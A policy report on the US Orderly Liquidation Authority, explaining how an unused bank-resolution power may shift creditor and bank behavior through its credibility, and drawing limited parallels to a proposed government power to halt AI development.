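# How credible standby resolution powers change firm behavior before any crisis: evidence from banks and its bearing on AI halt powers

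## The power to wind down a failing bank, and how an unused power could change behavior

The Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) lets US regulators seize a failing financial company and wind it down outside the bankruptcy courts. Congress created it in July 2010 as Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. It was meant to let even the largest bank fail without taxpayers covering its losses or the rest of the financial system collapsing too. Regulators have never used the power.

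Any effect OLA has had so far must therefore have come through expectations. Banks and the investors who lend to them may have behaved differently because they knew the power existed. Whether they did is relevant to a newer proposal to give government a standing power to halt the development of a dangerous AI system. Such a power might also change what companies do long before anyone uses it.

### The rescues of 2008 and the Lehman bankruptcy

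*Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis* (Sykes, 2018) explains that officials have historically had two bad options when a very large financial firm gets into trouble. They can bail it out with public money, or they can let it fail and risk destabilizing everyone else. A bank is "too big to fail" when its creditors, those it owes money to, believe that officials will probably choose the bailout. This belief predates 2008. One common account, retold in American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*, starts in 1984 with Continental Illinois, then the seventh or eighth largest bank in the country. Regulators guaranteed all of its deposits, including those far above the insurance limit, and its bondholders lost nothing, though its managers lost their jobs and the government ended up owning nearly 80 percent of the bank.

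A creditor who expects a rescue has little reason to charge for risk. That charge is usually measured by the credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe rate, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A bank that creditors consider too big to fail pays a smaller spread than its risks warrant, and the difference is its funding advantage. *Prone to Fail* (Duffie 2018) describes creditors before the crisis competing to lend to the largest firms at "razor thin" spreads. Regulators were relying on the same creditors to keep those firms in check. As a result, five big investment banks (Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley) had very little shareholders' money relative to their debt. Much of that debt was short-term, and lenders could pull it at the first sign of trouble.

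In 2008 officials improvised their responses to failing financial firms. *The Orderly Liquidation Authority* (Massman, 2014) lists the sums involved. The Federal Reserve lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns. The Treasury promised up to $100 billion each to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Official support for the insurer AIG began with an $85 billion credit line and eventually reached $182.3 billion. Lehman Brothers got no such help and filed for bankruptcy in September.

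Lehman's long bankruptcy destroyed a great deal of value, and panic spread through the markets. Duffie argues that the damage was unavoidable once Lehman failed because nobody had built a safe way to wind down a large bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and closes failed banks, had decades of practice with ordinary insured banks, but before 2010 it had no authority over their parent companies or over an investment bank like Lehman. Congress heard complaints about both the bailouts and the bankruptcy, and OLA was its attempt at an alternative to both.

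Massman cautions that some scholars doubt Lehman's failure did much direct damage to other firms. They think the panic came from investors everywhere reassessing mortgage-backed securities at the same time. To the extent they are right, an orderly way to close one firm would not have stopped the crisis.

### How the authority works

Bankruptcy is still the first option for a failing bank holding company, and the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) is the backup. Officials keep no list of the companies they would use OLA on. They decide whether to use it when a particular company is close to failing.

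The decision takes what regulators call three keys. For a banking group, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must each vote to recommend seizure. For a securities broker or an insurer, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the director of the Federal Insurance Office replaces the FDIC. The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President, and must make seven findings, listed in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*. The most important are that the company is in default or in danger of default, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm US financial stability, that no private solution is available, and that seizure would reduce the harm. In judging that last point, the Secretary must consider whether using the power would encourage creditors and shareholders to take more risk in future.

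A company is "in default or in danger of default" if any one of four things is true:

- It has entered bankruptcy, or is likely to do so promptly.
- It has suffered, or is likely to suffer, losses that wipe out substantially all of its capital, with no reasonable prospect of avoiding them.
- Its assets are, or are likely to be, worth less than what it owes.
- It cannot pay its bills in the normal course of business, or is likely to become unable to.

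The word "likely" lets officials act before the company runs out of money. But all four conditions concern the company's own finances, so a bank that takes reckless risks and still looks solvent does not meet the test.

If the company's directors object, the Secretary petitions the federal district court in Washington under seal. The judge has 24 hours to rule and may review only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company is a financial company and is in default or in danger of default. If the judge does not rule in time, the petition is granted automatically under the U.S. Code. The company can appeal, but no court can pause the seizure during the appeal.

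The FDIC then becomes the receiver, which means it takes over the powers of the company's shareholders, directors and officers. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes what it would do next. A large American bank is a group of companies, headed by a parent that owns the insured bank, a securities broker and many other subsidiaries. Under its "single point of entry" strategy, the FDIC would seize only the parent. It would move the parent's assets, chiefly its stakes in the subsidiaries, into a temporary "bridge" company with a new board and chief executive. The parent's shares and its long-term unsecured debt would stay in the receivership. The subsidiaries would keep operating, and depositors would keep access to their money.

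Suppose the parent has $100 billion of shareholders' equity and $120 billion of long-term debt, all invested in the subsidiaries, and the subsidiaries lose $130 billion. The parent's assets are now worth $90 billion. The shareholders get nothing. The bondholders, who are owed $120 billion, get new shares and bonds worth $90 billion in the company that emerges, a loss of 25%. This process is called a bail-in, because shareholders and creditors absorb the losses instead of taxpayers. The FDIC expects it to take at least nine months, and the receivership must end within three years, apart from limited extensions.

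A bridge company with a sound balance sheet could still run out of cash if frightened lenders stayed away. To prevent this, the Treasury can extend a temporary credit line, the Orderly Liquidation Fund. At first the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the failed company's total assets, so a bank with $3 trillion of assets could draw $300 billion. To borrow more, or for longer than 30 days, the FDIC needs a repayment plan approved by the Treasury, and the limit then becomes 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The government is repaid before the failed company's other creditors. If the assets fall short, the FDIC must charge the difference to other large financial companies, generally those with $50 billion or more in assets.

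### The reforms that came with it

Title I of the Act that created OLA also requires the largest banks to file living wills, plans that show how the bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy without wrecking the financial system. If a bank leaves serious problems in its plan unfixed, regulators can restrict its growth or make it sell businesses. The United States has eight global systemically important banks (GSIBs), whose failure could damage the world financial system. They and other large banks have filed several rounds of these plans since 2013, and the GSIBs have simplified their corporate structures over that period.

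A bail-in also requires debt that can take losses when the bank fails. A Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2017 requires each GSIB's parent company to keep a minimum amount of loss-absorbing capacity, part of it in plain long-term debt. The same rule bars the parent from most short-term borrowing. Other rules adopted in 2017 stop trading partners from canceling their contracts as soon as a bank enters resolution, the general term for a managed wind-down or restructuring by public authorities. Throughout the decade, regulators also raised the amount of capital (shareholders' money) that large banks must hold against losses.

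All of this makes OLA's own effect hard to isolate. In Duffie's figures, leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its shareholders' equity, fell a long way at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley after the crisis. OLA may have contributed by making their creditors more demanding. But both firms had become bank holding companies in 2008, two years before OLA existed, and the much stricter supervision that followed could have produced the same fall even if OLA had no effect.

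### From expectation to behavior

The power to wind down a failing bank could change the bank's behavior even if the power is never used, by reversing the effect of being too big to fail. Creditors come to expect losses if the bank fails, so they charge more to lend to it, and more still when it takes bigger risks. Risky business then earns the bank less, so the bank does less of it or funds more of it with shareholders' money.

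A rough formula helps. Ignoring any extra reward investors want for bearing uncertainty, a creditor's spread should be about

spread = p × q × L

where p is the chance that the bank fails in a given year, q is the chance that officials then impose losses on creditors instead of rescuing them, and L is the share of their money that creditors lose if that happens. With no hope of rescue q would be 1 and the spread would be p × L. The funding advantage is the gap between the two, p × (1 − q) × L. OLA is supposed to raise q. Higher capital requirements mostly lower p. The table uses invented values, with L fixed at 25 percent as in the example above.

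| | p | q | Spread (basis points) | Funding advantage (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 1% | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| OLA alone | 1% | 60% | 15 | 10 |
| Capital rules alone | 0.5% | 20% | 2.5 | 10 |
| Both | 0.5% | 60% | 7.5 | 5 |

Either reform alone halves the funding advantage, so a researcher who finds that the advantage shrank cannot tell which reform was responsible. The spread is more informative because OLA raises it and capital rules lower it, but the two reforms arrived together and their effects on the spread partly cancel out.

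A bank's behavior depends less on the level of the spread than on how the spread responds to risk. American Action Forum quotes a policymaker who says that, for management, too big to fail means the cost of debt hardly changes when the bank's investments get riskier. The deterrent is the extra interest a bank pays when it takes more risk. In the formula, a bank that doubles its chance of failure from 1 to 2 percent pays an extra 5 basis points when q is 20 percent and 15 when q is 60 percent.

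Single point of entry protects depositors and others who lend to the subsidiaries, so the pressure should come from holders of the parent's bonds and shares. The power could also influence executives more directly. Those responsible for the failure lose their jobs, and the FDIC can recover pay from senior executives. Under the U.S. Code's *Ban on certain activities by senior executives and directors*, regulators can also bar the worst offenders from the industry for at least two years. An executive might take that threat seriously even if bondholders weren't watching the bank closely.

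The chain can break at several points, most obviously at q. Creditors may doubt that officials would use the power, since a rescue can look better once a crisis has begun. They may also doubt that the procedure works. FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg conceded in April 2024 that there would be questions about whether it can be done until the agency had successfully resolved a US GSIB (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman, raised a harder problem at a 2012 meeting that Massman cites. He thought the procedure had become plausible for one very large failing bank, but that a real crisis would more likely bring down several together. The law scholar Arthur Wilmarth, in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, argues that the parent's shareholders and bondholders could not cover a failed megabank's losses, which would leave the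 government paying again.

Officials have kept the power but still worry about it. In 2018 the Treasury Department recommended retaining OLA for extraordinary circumstances, with changes. In May 2026 FDIC Chairman Travis Hill wrote in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that the agency was still reevaluating many aspects of how it would resolve a large bank. A month later Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, told the board that the agency's ability to carry out resolutions was not where it needed to be (*Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, 2026). At the same meeting the agency proposed cutting by more than half the information that large insured banks file under a rule separate from the living wills. According to S&P Global, board members expect the more targeted filings to speed up a resolution. This record gives investors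 some reasons to keep q low, but it doesn't show what creditors believe.

If creditors also think a bank has almost no chance of failing, so that p is close to zero, their spread will be close to zero however firmly they believe in OLA. Duffie discusses the view of the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer that investors before 2008 gave irrationally low odds to disaster. This is a rival to the too-big-to-fail explanation for the very thin spreads of the pre-crisis years. If it accounts for much of them, a credible threat of losses would have helped less than the too-big-to-fail explanation implies.

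The bank could pay the higher spread and continue the risky business if it were profitable enough, or it could borrow more through subsidiaries whose creditors expect protection. The long-term debt rule limits the second option by requiring the parent to keep a minimum amount of exposed debt outstanding.

### Three things an AI halt power might do

In this report, a halt power is a government's legal authority to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of an AI model. Suppose a legislature created one and, as with OLA, nobody used it for years.

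A power to halt AI development might deter reckless scaling. A developer that expected a halt order for it would have reason to invest in safeguards earlier, or to hold back a training run it could not justify.

The law might instead provoke a race. Developers who saw it coming could hurry to train and release their most powerful models before it took effect, especially if they expected grandfathering, an exemption for existing products. The same law could still deter developers after enactment.

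A halt power might also change little if developers doubt that any government would use it, or think the conditions for using it will never be met. The likeliest outcome depends a good deal on the terms of the law, including those in the bills now before Congress.

The banking evidence applies only partly to AI halt powers, because OLA withdraws an expected rescue after a company has failed, while a halt stops an activity before it causes harm. By the time officials use OLA, the company's shareholders have already lost most of their money. A halt could fall on a thriving company with a valuable product, which would have more to fear from the power and more reason to fight it. Officials would also have less evidence to justify a halt. They can judge the danger of default from a company's balance sheet, but they would have to forecast the danger from an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone,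 and developers could dispute that forecast.

OLA puts pressure on banks mainly through bondholders, who reprice a bank's debt when they expect losses. A halt order would threaten an AI developer directly, through lost revenue and lost time against competitors, whether or not its lenders noticed. Racing to act before the law takes effect also has no close parallel in the OLA case, since a bank gains nothing by failing sooner.

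## Theory: when creditors believe that a failing bank will not be rescued

The Dodd-Frank Act lets officials impose losses on a failed bank's creditors but doesn't require it, so creditors have to guess whether officials will do so. A power is credible to the degree that firms and investors expect officials to use it when its conditions are met. Economists had reasons to doubt the credibility of such powers long before the Act created the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA).

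### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

The main reason is time inconsistency, in which the best policy to promise in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with houses on a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built there, but once the houses exist, building dams and levees is better than letting them flood. If people were sure that the government would never build the dams, they would live somewhere else. Because they know that it will, they build houses on the flood plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

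The formal version has two periods. Let S be social welfare, x₁ and x₂ what private people do in each period, and π₂ the government's policy in period two. A government that waits until period two to decide takes x₁ as given, and picks the policy that satisfies

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could bind itself in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

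The part outside the brackets measures how much people's earlier choices respond to the policy they expect, and the part inside measures how much those choices affect welfare. For banks, π₂ is the generosity of a rescue and x₁ is the risk they take beforehand. If banks take more risk when they expect a rescue, and the extra risk does harm, a government that decides case by case will be too generous. Kydland and Prescott stress that even far-sighted officials can make this mistake. Officials may weigh every future consequence of a rescue, but by then banks have already taken the risks that expecting it encouraged.

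A banking crisis can be laid out as a game with four steps:

1. The government announces that it will not rescue a failing bank.
2. Creditors decide what to charge the bank, and the bank decides how much to borrow and what risks to take.
3. The risks pay off, or the bank comes close to failing.
4. If the bank is failing, the government decides what to do.

We can solve it by starting at the last step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disorderly collapse would cost the country $200 billion and a rescue $50 billion. At step 4 the government rescues the bank, whatever it announced at step 1. Creditors can work this out at step 2, so they charge little for risk. The bank then borrows more and takes more risk, which makes failure more likely at step 3.

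OLA adds another option at step 4, an orderly wind-down, which changes creditors' expectations only if it would cost less than a rescue. If it would cost $30 billion, the government would choose it, and creditors would expect losses without having to trust a promise. If it would cost $80 billion, the government would still rescue the bank, and OLA would make no difference.

Officials who dislike rescues face the same trade-off. The Federal Reserve lent to AIG in 2008 even though, as its chairman at the time, Ben Bernanke, put it, "We very, very much did not want to make the loan" (quoted in Money and Banking's *Ending Too Big to Fail*, 2016).

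Chari and Kehoe (2016), in *A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts*, assume that no law can prevent bailouts. They argue that a government faced with widespread bankruptcies will find a way to raise taxes and buy up the debts of failing firms. The distortion occurs earlier, while the bank and its creditors are counting on a rescue. By the time the bank is failing, it has already taken its risks and its managers have already been careful or careless, so a rescue appears to avoid the costs of bankruptcy without distorting anything. In a companion article, *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2016), the problem arises even when private markets would be efficient on their own.

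Chari and Kehoe credit OLA with removing two of the three costs they attribute to rescues. When a bank's own creditors absorb its losses, households don't pay higher taxes to cover them, and healthy firms don't subsidize reckless ones. The third cost remains because each bank ignores how much its own borrowing adds to total losses in a crisis, and so to the scale of the government's intervention. Banks therefore grow too large and borrow too much even with a working resolution power. Chari and Kehoe propose limiting banks' debt relative to shareholders' money and taxing their size.

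In the model, writing down a bank's debts leaves its managers and inside shareholders better off, which makes them less careful. But under OLA, shareholders are paid last and the managers responsible for the failure lose their jobs, so this effect may be smaller than the model implies.

The economist John Cochrane has a more basic doubt about whether officials would use a resolution power to impose losses quickly, as Chari and Kehoe assume. In *Chari and Kehoe on bailouts*, Cochrane (2016) expects officials to hear large creditors screaming down the phone and "swiftly bail out creditors once again". He also thinks that a bank too complex for bankruptcy is too complex for a Treasury Secretary to carve up in a weekend. Single point of entry partly answers this second objection, since nobody would have to carve up the subsidiaries, but it doesn't stop large creditors from pressing officials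 for a bailout.

### From the chance of a rescue to the price of debt

Creditors seldom treat a rescue as certain or impossible, so prices should depend on how likely they think it is. Call the chance of a rescue b, so that q in the earlier formula is 1 − b. A creditor lends $1 for a year at the safe interest rate r plus a spread s. With probability p × (1 − b), the bank fails and nobody rescues it, and the creditor loses a share L of the repayment. The creditor therefore expects to get back

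(1 + r + s) × [1 − p × (1 − b) × L]

A safe loan would return 1 + r. Setting the two equal and dropping the terms that are too small to matter gives the earlier formula, with 1 − b in place of q:

spread = p × (1 − b) × L

Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and its creditors would lose 60 percent of their money if it failed without a rescue. If they put the chance of a rescue at 70 percent, they charge 18 basis points for the risk (1% × 30% × 60%). If the chance of a rescue drops to 30 percent, they charge 42. They would charge 60 if they expected no rescue at all, so the bank's funding advantage has fallen from 42 basis points to 18.

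Suppose the bank has $120 billion of debt and is considering a new business that would earn $300 million a year before any change in borrowing costs, but would double its chance of failure to 2 percent. If creditors put the chance of a rescue at 70 percent, the added risk raises the spread by 18 basis points, or $216 million a year, and the bank goes ahead. If they put it at 30 percent, the spread rises by 42 basis points, or $504 million a year, and the business loses money. In practice, borrowing costs would rise gradually, because a bank pays the new rate on long-term debt only as it replaces old bonds.

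This works even if nobody at the bank thinks about rescues. Duffie argues that before 2008 the creditors, rather than the banks, counted on a government rescue. The banks only had to notice that they could borrow cheaply.

Under this formula, OLA could also change creditors' beliefs without much changing the spread. A good resolution procedure should destroy less value than a chaotic bankruptcy, so it may lower L as well as the chance of a rescue. If creditors' expected loss falls from 60 to 25 percent while the chance of a rescue falls from 70 to 30 percent, the spread only moves from 18 basis points to 17.5, even though creditors have become far less confident of a rescue. Researchers have to estimate that confidence indirectly, as Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) do from market prices in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*.

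### Why banks take the same risks together

The chance of a rescue also depends on how many other banks are in trouble. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, start from the fact that crisis tools are poorly targeted. A central bank that cuts interest rates to help struggling banks cuts them for everybody. The lower rates finance projects that aren't worth doing and encourage the next round of risky borrowing. Much of this harm is the same however many banks need help.

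Suppose there are eight banks, a rate cut costs the economy $60 billion, and each bank failure costs $20 billion. If two banks take the big gamble and lose, the central bank lets them fail, because their failures cost only $40 billion. If six lose, their failures would cost $120 billion, so the central bank cuts rates. A bank is therefore in danger if it gambles alone but fairly safe if five others gamble too. Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." The cautious bank gives up profits in good years to protect itself against a disaster that the authorities would have softened anyway.

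Two self-fulfilling outcomes are then possible. If banks expect the central bank to be tough, they stay smaller and hold enough cash to survive a shock, so the central bank has no reason to step in. If they expect it to be soft, they grow and hold no spare cash. When the shock comes, only an extreme rescue keeps them going, and the central bank provides it. The officials have the same aims and powers in both cases. A new law that moved everyone's expectations from soft to tough at once might therefore matter more than its practical effect on a rescue would suggest, though a law could also fail to move expectations at all.

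Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in this model, because many small banks exposed to the same shock are just as tempting to rescue, and banks choose to expose themselves to the same shocks. Paul Volcker worried that a real crisis would bring down several banks together. The model suggests that this would be less a matter of bad luck than something banks have a reason to arrange.

Suppose that 20 percent of a bank's possible failures would happen in calm times, when creditors see a 10 percent chance of a rescue, and 80 percent in a general crisis, when they see an 85 percent chance. The average chance of a rescue is then 70 percent. If officials gain a resolution power that works perfectly on a single bank but is useless in a general crisis, the average falls only to 68 percent, and the spread in the earlier example rises from 18 basis points to about 19.

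In the model in *Efficient Bailouts?* (Bianchi, 2016), firms that expect help in a systemic crisis take more risk, but the effect is limited if the help goes to everyone. Rescues targeted at individual firms make the economy much more vulnerable. A plausible reason is that a firm can cause its own failure but not a general crisis. If so, a power that works only for isolated failures would still prevent the more damaging kind of rescue, even though the spread barely moved.

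### Letting the worst bank fail

Philippon and Wang (2021), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, accept that no government will let several large banks fail at once, but they deny that this makes every bank safe. Although a crisis may determine how much support the banking system needs in total, officials still choose which banks get it.

Suppose two banks need $40 billion between them. Officials could give each $20 billion, but then neither would gain much from having been careful. Or they could give $30 billion to the bank that came through the crisis better and $10 billion to the other. The total is the same, so officials have no reason to abandon the plan when a crisis comes. But each bank now gets $20 billion more if it finishes ahead of its rival. With more banks, those above the median get more support than those below it. Taking the same gamble as everyone else no longer protects a bank,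 because it might still finish in the bottom half. Philippon and Wang show that the right gap between the two payments leads banks to choose the same level of safety that a planner would.

Officials can't punish the bank that comes last very much if it has nothing left to take. They can still widen the gap between it and the winners by giving the winners more, which is easiest for a government with plenty of money. A rich government can therefore make banks more careful, contrary to the common view that it makes them reckless because they know it can afford to save them.

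The scheme depends on healthy banks being able to take over a failed bank's customers and loans. If the worst performer does something no other bank can do, officials will be reluctant to let it fail. Connections between banks cause another problem, because when money given to one bank flows on to others, the cheapest way to calm a crisis is to save the most connected bank first. That bank is then fully insured and takes as much risk as it can. The scheme works again if officials can keep the money from flowing to other banks.

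Officials could use OLA to close the lowest-ranked bank, but nothing in the Act requires them to rank banks or to announce how they would choose. The GSIBs are also the banks most likely to be hard to replace and heavily connected. Philippon and Wang have therefore shown that a threat can be believable without a promise to end all rescues, but not that the United States has made such a threat.

### When a bail-in would reveal bad news

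Officials may also hesitate because other lenders could see a bail-in as a sign that the bank is in trouble. White and Walther (2019), in *Rules versus Discretion in Bank Resolution*, consider a regulator who knows more about a bank than the public does. Writing down the bank's long-term debt would strengthen the bank. But if the regulator does this only when the bank is in bad shape, short-term lenders will take the write-down as a warning and withdraw their money.

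Suppose a bank has to renew $100 billion of short-term loans. Lenders know that its assets are worth either $95 billion or $115 billion, with equal odds. They will renew if the bank promises them $105 billion, because half the time they get $105 billion and half the time $95 billion, which averages $100 billion. If they learn that the assets are worth $95 billion, no promise will get them to renew, so they run and the bank fails. Even wiping out all of the long-term debt wouldn't help, since the assets still wouldn't cover the short-term loans.

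When the public news about a bank is already bad, the best policy is therefore to impose the same tough bail-in whatever the regulator privately knows, so that lenders learn nothing from the write-down. But a regulator who privately knows that the bank is sound would like to reassure the market, and can do so by imposing a milder bail-in. Once lenders know that regulators do this, they will conclude from a tough bail-in that the news is bad, so regulators can no longer use one to conceal bad news.

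Here the lenders move last, and the damage comes from what they infer from the government's action, whereas in the flood plain example the government moves last and gives in to people who have already built. The remedy in both cases is to restrict officials' discretion in advance. White and Walther would require a tough bail-in after bad public news and let regulators use their judgment after good news. Contingent convertible bonds, which are written down automatically when a public measure of the bank's health falls far enough, would have the same effect.

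White and Walther cite OLA as a power with wide discretion, since it depends on officials' judgments about default and financial stability. Their model suggests that officials might use it late or too gently, even if they wanted creditors to bear losses. However, Colliard and Gromb (2020), in *Financial Restructuring and Resolution of Banks*, find that strict rules can lengthen the negotiations in which a troubled bank's shareholders and creditors try to restructure it themselves.

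### Lacker's objection and the defenders' reply

Jeffrey Lacker (2013), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, told a House subcommittee that the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) could sustain the expectation of rescues. He described "too big to fail" as a loop. Creditors who expect protection lend cheaply and for short periods. Officials then fear the effects of a failure at a bank that depends on short-term loans, so they protect its creditors, which confirms what the creditors expected.

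OLA could reinforce this loop because it lets the FDIC treat creditors with similar claims differently, as long as each gets at least what a liquidation would have paid, and provides a Treasury credit line to fund the extra payments. Lacker argued that short-term lenders may expect to be favored, and that regulators will then feel forced to pay them to avoid the turmoil that would follow if they didn't.

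Lacker wanted large banks to go through bankruptcy without government money. Living wills would make this feasible, and Congress could eventually wind down OLA along with the Fed's emergency lending powers. With a court's approval, a bankrupt company can borrow from private lenders by promising to repay them first. A bank that doubted it could raise enough this way would have a reason to rely less on short-term loans before it got into trouble.

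His testimony included a Richmond Fed estimate that 57 percent of the financial sector's liabilities had an explicit or implicit government guarantee at the end of 2011, up from about 45 percent in 1999. This is weak evidence about OLA because the staff decided which debts to count by asking what creditors might reasonably expect, and they included large banks' short-term debts partly because OLA allows the FDIC to favor those debts. A narrower count gave 37 percent.

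OLA's defenders say creditors expected rescues before 2008 because nobody knew how to close a giant bank without wrecking the economy. Duffie argues that bail-in under OLA, together with the temporary ban on canceling derivatives contracts, removes much of that reason. He adds that borrowing costs depend less on whether the procedure works well than on whether creditors believe officials would try it. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew, quoted by White and Walther, gave the official view in 2013, saying that resolution authority and living wills made clear that shareholders, creditors and executives, not taxpayers, would be responsible for a failure.

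White and Walther's model also gives a reason to have the credit line. A fund that can support a struggling bank calms its short-term lenders, so regulators can act on bad news without starting a run. Without such a fund, regulators would have more reason to hold back. By protecting short-term lenders, the fund may therefore make the threat of losses for bondholders credible.

Lacker's alternative also has a credibility problem. As Chari and Kehoe's starting assumption implies, abolishing OLA and the Fed's emergency powers would not stop a frightened Congress from funding a rescue. Creditors might also conclude that officials with no orderly way to close a bank would be more likely to rescue it.

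Part of his objection has become weaker since 2013. The parent companies of GSIBs can no longer take on most kinds of short-term debt, so the FDIC has few short-term lenders to favor at the parent. But his worry about fragile short-term funding still applies to the subsidiaries, where single point of entry protects the lenders.

### Four conditions for a credible threat

None of these authors lists the conditions under which creditors should believe a threat of losses, but their arguments point to four.

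Officials need a usable tool for resolving a failing bank. Money and Banking's *E Pluribus Unum* draws that lesson from Lehman, a $600 billion firm whose failure took extraordinary efforts by central banks to contain. Two European bail-ins in 2017 only partly demonstrated such a tool. White and Walther recount that creditors of Spain's Banco Popular took losses, but the resolution relied on a sale to Santander, a much larger competitor that contributed substantial capital. A failing global systemically important bank might find no such buyer. In Italy, the government wrote down the debt of Monte dei Paschi di Siena and then used public funds to support its creditors.

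Using the tool must cost less than a rescue at the moment of decision. That cost depends on circumstances as well as on the law. It is lower when one bank fails and others can take over its business. It is higher when many banks fail together or when losses would set off a run, so the same power can be credible against one reckless bank but not against eight.

Officials must also be willing to act. OLA requires approval from the Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury, so reluctance at any one of them is enough to block it. *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note from the French business school EDHEC, calls governments' resolve to use bail-in the next challenge, and the rescues of 2023 suggest that governments are still strongly inclined to protect creditors.

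Finally, the trigger should be visible, so that creditors can tell in advance when they will take losses and learn nothing new from the bail-in itself. An automatic trigger, like the one in a contingent convertible bond, also makes the outcome depend less on whether officials are willing to act. OLA has no automatic trigger. Creditors can follow a bank's published losses, but they cannot know whether the Treasury Secretary will find that its failure would endanger the financial system.

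## Market prices: whether large US banks lost their funding advantage

Insuring a large US bank's debt against default cost about 0.25 percent a year in 2007 and about 1 percent in 2022, according to the Financial Services Forum, a trade association for the largest US banks. Over roughly the same period, those banks' capital more than tripled, to $997 billion, which should have made them less likely to fail and their debt cheaper to insure. One explanation for the higher price is that creditors counted less on a rescue.

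Berndt and colleagues make the most detailed case for this explanation. They study wholesale debt, which banks owe to professional investors rather than insured depositors. They find that, for the same risk of insolvency, large US banks paid spreads on this debt about 170 percent higher after the crisis than before it. A spread of 20 basis points, for example, would have risen to 54.

### From prices to the chance of a rescue

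A bank may pay more to borrow because it has become riskier, or because its creditors think a rescue is less likely. Berndt and colleagues separate the two using each bank's distance to default, the number of standard deviations between the value of the bank's assets and the level at which it would fail. Suppose a bank has $110 billion of assets, would fail at $100 billion, and sees its assets rise or fall by about 5 percent in a typical year. Its distance to default is ln(110/100) ÷ 0.05, or about 1.9. Doubling the volatility of its assets would halve that distance.

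A bank with a distance of 2 in 2015 should be about as likely to fail as one with a distance of 2 in 2005. If creditors charge the 2015 bank more, they must think a rescue is less likely, expect to lose more without one, or want a higher return for the same risk.

In a 2019 presentation of the work, Berndt and colleagues start from the spread formula, in which p is the chance of failure, b the chance of a rescue and L the share of their money that creditors lose without one. They rearrange it as

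log[spread / (1 − b)] = log p + log L

They predict log p from distance to default, controlling for changes in the extra return that investors demand on risky corporate debt in general. Then they look for two rescue probabilities, one for before the crisis and one for after, that let a single relationship between distance to default and spreads fit both periods.

A bank's share price includes the value of its cheap borrowing, so a given share price implies weaker assets when a rescue is likely than when it is unlikely. Berndt and colleagues therefore recalculate the distance to default for every rescue probability they try.

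They also need to assume what happens when a bank fails. In their model, the government rescues a bank by putting in enough capital to bring its bonds back to face value, and takes all of the shares in return. Without a rescue, bondholders lose money. Two further assumptions are that only big banks can expect a rescue, and that the extra return investors want on big banks' debt changes only in proportion to the extra return on other companies' debt.

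Prices alone can't determine both rescue probabilities, because it is hard to estimate how much a big bank's creditors would lose without a rescue. In the 2019 version, Berndt and colleagues assumed a rescue probability for the years after the crisis and estimated the probability before it. The table gives their results for GSIBs. The last column shows the chance of no rescue after the crisis divided by the chance of no rescue before it, which is the factor by which the spread rises at a given level of risk.

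| Assumed chance of a rescue after the crisis | Estimated chance before the crisis | Rise in the spread at the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 63% | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 56% | 2.0 times |
| 0% | 49% | 2.0 times |

The estimated pre-crisis chance of a rescue ranges from 49 to 67 percent, but the spread roughly doubles in every row. Prices are therefore a much better guide to the change in creditors' expectations than to their level before or after the crisis. The change was smaller for large banks that are not GSIBs. If their creditors saw a 20 percent chance of a rescue after the crisis, they had seen a 52 percent chance before it, and the spread rose by a factor of 1.7. This makes sense if the biggest banks had benefited most from the prospect of a rescue.

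The published version covers six banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Berndt and colleagues fitted their model to the banks' financial statements and the prices of their debt, shares and stock options, and estimated the probability of a rescue for each month. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, which published the paper, creditors saw about a 5 percent chance before the crisis that the government would let creditors of one of these banks take losses. That figure rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and later reached as much as 20 percent. A rescue was still much more likely, at roughly 87 percent on average.

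The spread depends on the chance of *no* rescue, so a rise in that chance from 5 to 13 percent multiplies the spread by 2.6. This is how a change that may look small could produce a 170 percent rise in borrowing costs.

By the same arithmetic, large banks kept most of their funding advantage. Creditors who see an 87 percent chance of a rescue charge a spread only 13 percent as large as they would if they expected none. The discount shrank only from 95 percent to 87 percent, even though the spread more than doubled.

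These levels are hard to take literally, partly because the 2019 figures were so different and partly because of the spreads they imply. If a bank paid 25 basis points in 2007 while its creditors saw a 5 percent chance of no rescue, the simple formula implies that it would have paid 500 with no chance of rescue, about what a company with a junk rating pays. The true figure would be lower, because a bank without the prospect of a rescue would have borrowed less, but the example is still a reason to trust the direction of the change more than the levels.

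Berndt and colleagues also report a statistical uncertainty range for each month's estimate, which they get by repeating the calculation on resampled data. The range accounts for noise in prices, but not for mistaken assumptions in the model.

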